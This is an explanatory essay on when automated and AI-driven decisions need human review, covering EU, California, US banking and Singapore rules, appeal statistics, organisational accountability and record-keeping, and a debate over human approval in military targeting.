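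National courts and the Court of Justice have not yet ruled on the question. An organisation that relies on system-level oversight should at least make sure its staff can find and reverse a single decision, because that power is expressly included in the text.

### Why the answer depends on the field

A 2026 California law bars employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Unlike with most other decisions in the state, a person has to take part before the worker loses the job.

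The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision technology, which businesses must follow by 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and loans. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance, explain its use of the technology on request and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

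The two approaches suit different numbers of decisions. An employer that fires 20 people a year can easily review each case. If 5,000 people apply for its jobs, the same employer may prefer to let software sort the applications and have a person hear appeals.

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance calls for banks to test and monitor their models and have independent staff challenge them, with more effort for models that matter more. It doesn't call for a person to be involved in each decision, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. Separately, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. A bank can therefore follow the guidance and still break the law in an individual case.

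Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk, financial institutions should match their controls to the risk and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Its framework for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, adds detail on authorising, recording and escalating an agent's actions. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes both documents. By its reading, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve a person's judgment, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not.

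The article cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. This cost gives banks a reason to remove human checkpoints, and the article says they should explain what risk each checkpoint they keep controls. It also says a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything.

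Regulators require limits on automated trading instead of human review of each order, an approach that differs even more from California's rule on firing. A broker can usually compensate a client with money for a bad trade, but a worker who loses a job may also lose a home before anyone corrects the mistake.

### The argument for individual consideration

Some people would object to automated refusals even if the law allowed them and the error rate were very low. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

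1. When a decision seriously affects someone, they are owed a decision based on the facts of their own case.
2. Decision logic written or learned in advance takes account of some facts and leaves out others.
3. In some cases, a fact that it leaves out should change the result.
4. Nobody can list those cases beforehand. Only a person who examines the case and hears from the individual can recognise them.
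5. So a person should consider each case before the decision takes effect.

Suppose a woman applies to buy a bed in instalments. Her income over the past six months is too low to qualify because she was on parental leave, but she returns to full pay next week. Refusing her is statistically reasonable, since most applicants with her recent income would struggle to repay, but it is a poor decision in her case.

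Reuben Binns (2022), a computing researcher at the University of Oxford, defends a version of this argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. He uses "individual justice" to mean the ideal that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. He acknowledges that this ideal can conflict with treating people consistently.

The second and fourth premises are weaker than they were when systems read only numbers. A language model can read the woman's letter and take her return to work into account. It may also misjudge the letter, and its developers can't foresee every explanation a customer might give, but the same is true of clerks. A defender of the argument could answer that people are owed a hearing from someone who can understand their situation and take responsibility for the result. That answer no longer depends on whether clerks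 or models make fewer mistakes.

Consistent rules can be fairer than case-by-case judgment. Two clerks may decide the same application differently because one is tired or more generous. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A customer whose price depends this much on which underwriter handles the case has hardly received justice as an individual.

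This reply answers only part of the argument, because consistency rules out arbitrary differences between people but doesn't supply a missing fact. A rule that ignores parental leave treats all returning parents alike and is wrong about all of them. Robodebt also applied its averaging rule consistently.

The other reply is to accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion. If a human reviewer needs to hear only the unusual cases, the customer can ask for a review when the automatic decision is wrong. The woman explains her leave, a clerk looks at her pay and the retailer reverses the refusal. The GDPR's exceptions and the new UK rules take roughly this approach.

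### How much protection is a right to appeal?

Review on request protects people only if they ask for it, and most don't. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that in 2023, private insurers running Medicare plans for older and disabled people fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

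That is about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals. Nobody challenged the more than 2.8 million other denials. The reversal rate for appeals doesn't apply to these denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document. But if one in five of the unchallenged denials was wrong, about 565,000 errors went uncorrected, far more than the number of denials reversed on appeal. The figures cover decisions by staff as well as software.

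Michigan provides more direct evidence that people who don't appeal a decision don't necessarily agree with it. Its unemployment agency reversed about 34,000 of its computer's fraud findings even though the people accused had not appealed.

People may not appeal because they never saw the notice, don't know what went wrong, expect to lose or can't spare the time. The retailer can lower some of these barriers by stating the specific reason for a refusal, putting a button for human review beside it, and accepting a short message or a photograph instead of a form. It can also use a successful appeal to find similar mistakes. If the woman's case shows that the system mishandles parental leave, staff can search for every similar refusal and reopen them all, including those of customers who never complained.

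The timing of human oversight is harder to fix. The Global Privacy Assembly, a network of data protection authorities, said in 2025 that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people have recourse only after they feel a decision's effects. Palmer quotes this statement in *The red flag for AI?* and disagrees. He compares a human check before every decision to the British law of 1865 that made a man walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. He would instead test systems beforehand, monitor them, halt them when they go wrong and give people a quick way to contest decisions. But he accepts that for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, the right control is a human who can hear the person and change the outcome.

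In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The court weighed the person's interest in the benefits, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government.

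By that reasoning, a customer who is refused instalments on a bed can probably wait a day for a review. An agency that plans to stop someone's only income should tell them first and keep paying while they respond. It could delay each proposed cut for 14 days and have a staff member contact everyone who hasn't answered, so that no one loses payments just because they didn't reply.

### Who answers for a decision nobody saw?

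An organisation can't escape responsibility by pointing out that no employee made the decision. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, to Jake Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The GDPR likewise places responsibility on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

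It is harder to say who, in the organisation or among its suppliers, should have prevented the harm. Suppose the supplier updates the retailer's credit model, and the new version treats irregular pay as a sign of risk, so it refuses credit to 300 nurses who work changing shifts. The finance director set the minimum score for credit before the update. The risk manager's chart shows a normal approval rate because the system approved more office workers that month. Nobody at the retailer sees any of the refusals.

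The retailer has to answer to the nurses, whatever it later recovers from its supplier. The finance director should answer for whether the minimum score was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and whether anyone was assigned to recheck it after an update. The risk manager should answer for watching only the overall rate, if the risk manager chose that chart. If a senior manager refused to pay for a better chart, that manager is partly responsible. The supplier should answer for whether it tested the update and warned its customers.

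Santoro would settle much of this before a government buys a system. Legislatures would set basic prohibitions and rights, agencies would turn them into policies for each use, and a supplier would have to show how its product enforces those policies to win the contract. The retailer can also set terms before it buys, by requiring advance notice of updates, access to test results and help with investigations.

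Without such a contract, suppliers may escape much of the cost. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and property damage but not the purely financial loss of someone wrongly refused credit.

Dividing responsibility can also leave each person with a plausible excuse. The director never saw the update, the manager's chart was normal, and the supplier's tests covered average accuracy. The retailer can prevent this by naming one senior person who answers for the whole system and has the power to stop it. The others still have to account for their own part, which requires records:

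| Who answers | What they should be able to explain | What record they need |
|---|---|---|
| The person who approved the logic or set a limit | Why it seemed reasonable | Test results, objections, date and version |
| The person who ran the monitor | What they saw and what they did | Every alert, including dismissed ones, with times |
| The supplier | What changed and what the tests covered | Version history, test results and notices to customers |
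| The clerk who heard an appeal | Which new facts mattered | The file, the reasons and proof that the correction took effect |

The retailer also needs to record, for each decision, the facts as the system received them, the versions of the model and rules, the limits in force, and the result. It should save the facts at the time, because a customer's address or income may change before anyone investigates. The retailer can test its records by asking staff who weren't involved to reconstruct a refusal from several months ago. If they can't say why the system refused the application, the retailer can't give the customer an honest reason.

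Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Someone who discovers a year later that a refusal was wrong may still need those logs. But they contain personal data, which the GDPR doesn't let an organisation keep indefinitely, so the retailer should match the retention period to the deadline for customer complaints.

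Staff who fear blame may be tempted to alter a record. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. This can reveal tampering, but it doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Someone who controls the whole log could also alter an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints after it, so the retailer should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outside party to keep.

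### The military argument for control by design

Santoro argues against relying on last-minute human approval when a machine may kill, which is where many people would most insist on a human decision. He writes in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, that such approval is least reliable in combat, where people are under stress, short of information and pressed for time.

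Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or a family. They look at how it moves, when it appears and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. Otherwise, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition when it is likely to fail.

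Any method will also lead to some missed real threats and some attacks on innocent people, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders should set that balance in advance through doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law, instead of leaving it to each soldier. People in the field would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, and intervene if they see any.

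He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by asking why one person under extreme pressure would do better in a situation so new that a model with extensive data can't handle it. On accountability, he points out that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. He would apply the same distinctions to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind a system.

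Santoro's case against individual overrides depends on the operator having no more information than the system, but sometimes the operator has more. A soldier who sees children climb out of a targeted van doesn't need superior intuition to know that the attack should stop. The law of war also applies to individual attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most countries but not the United States, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Someone or something therefore has to be able to stop that attack in time, which monitoring can't do if it only detects a trend a week later.

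Monitoring is also slow to reveal a fault when there are few cases. Suppose a system makes 50 attacks a week and 2% of them normally hit the wrong target. If a fault triples the error rate, the average rises from one wrongful attack a week to three. Chance alone would produce three or more in about one normal week in 13, so an observer who saw three in a week couldn't be sure that anything had changed. The observer would also need to know who each attack hit, and forces often learn that late or never.

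Santoro presents design and monitoring as complementary and doesn't propose removing people altogether. His argument gives good reason to decide the acceptable risks in advance and not to rely on a hurried approval as the main safeguard, but it doesn't justify taking away an operator's power to stop an attack when they can see something the system can't. Nobody can reverse an attack on the wrong van, whereas the retailer can pay a wrongly refused customer the next day.
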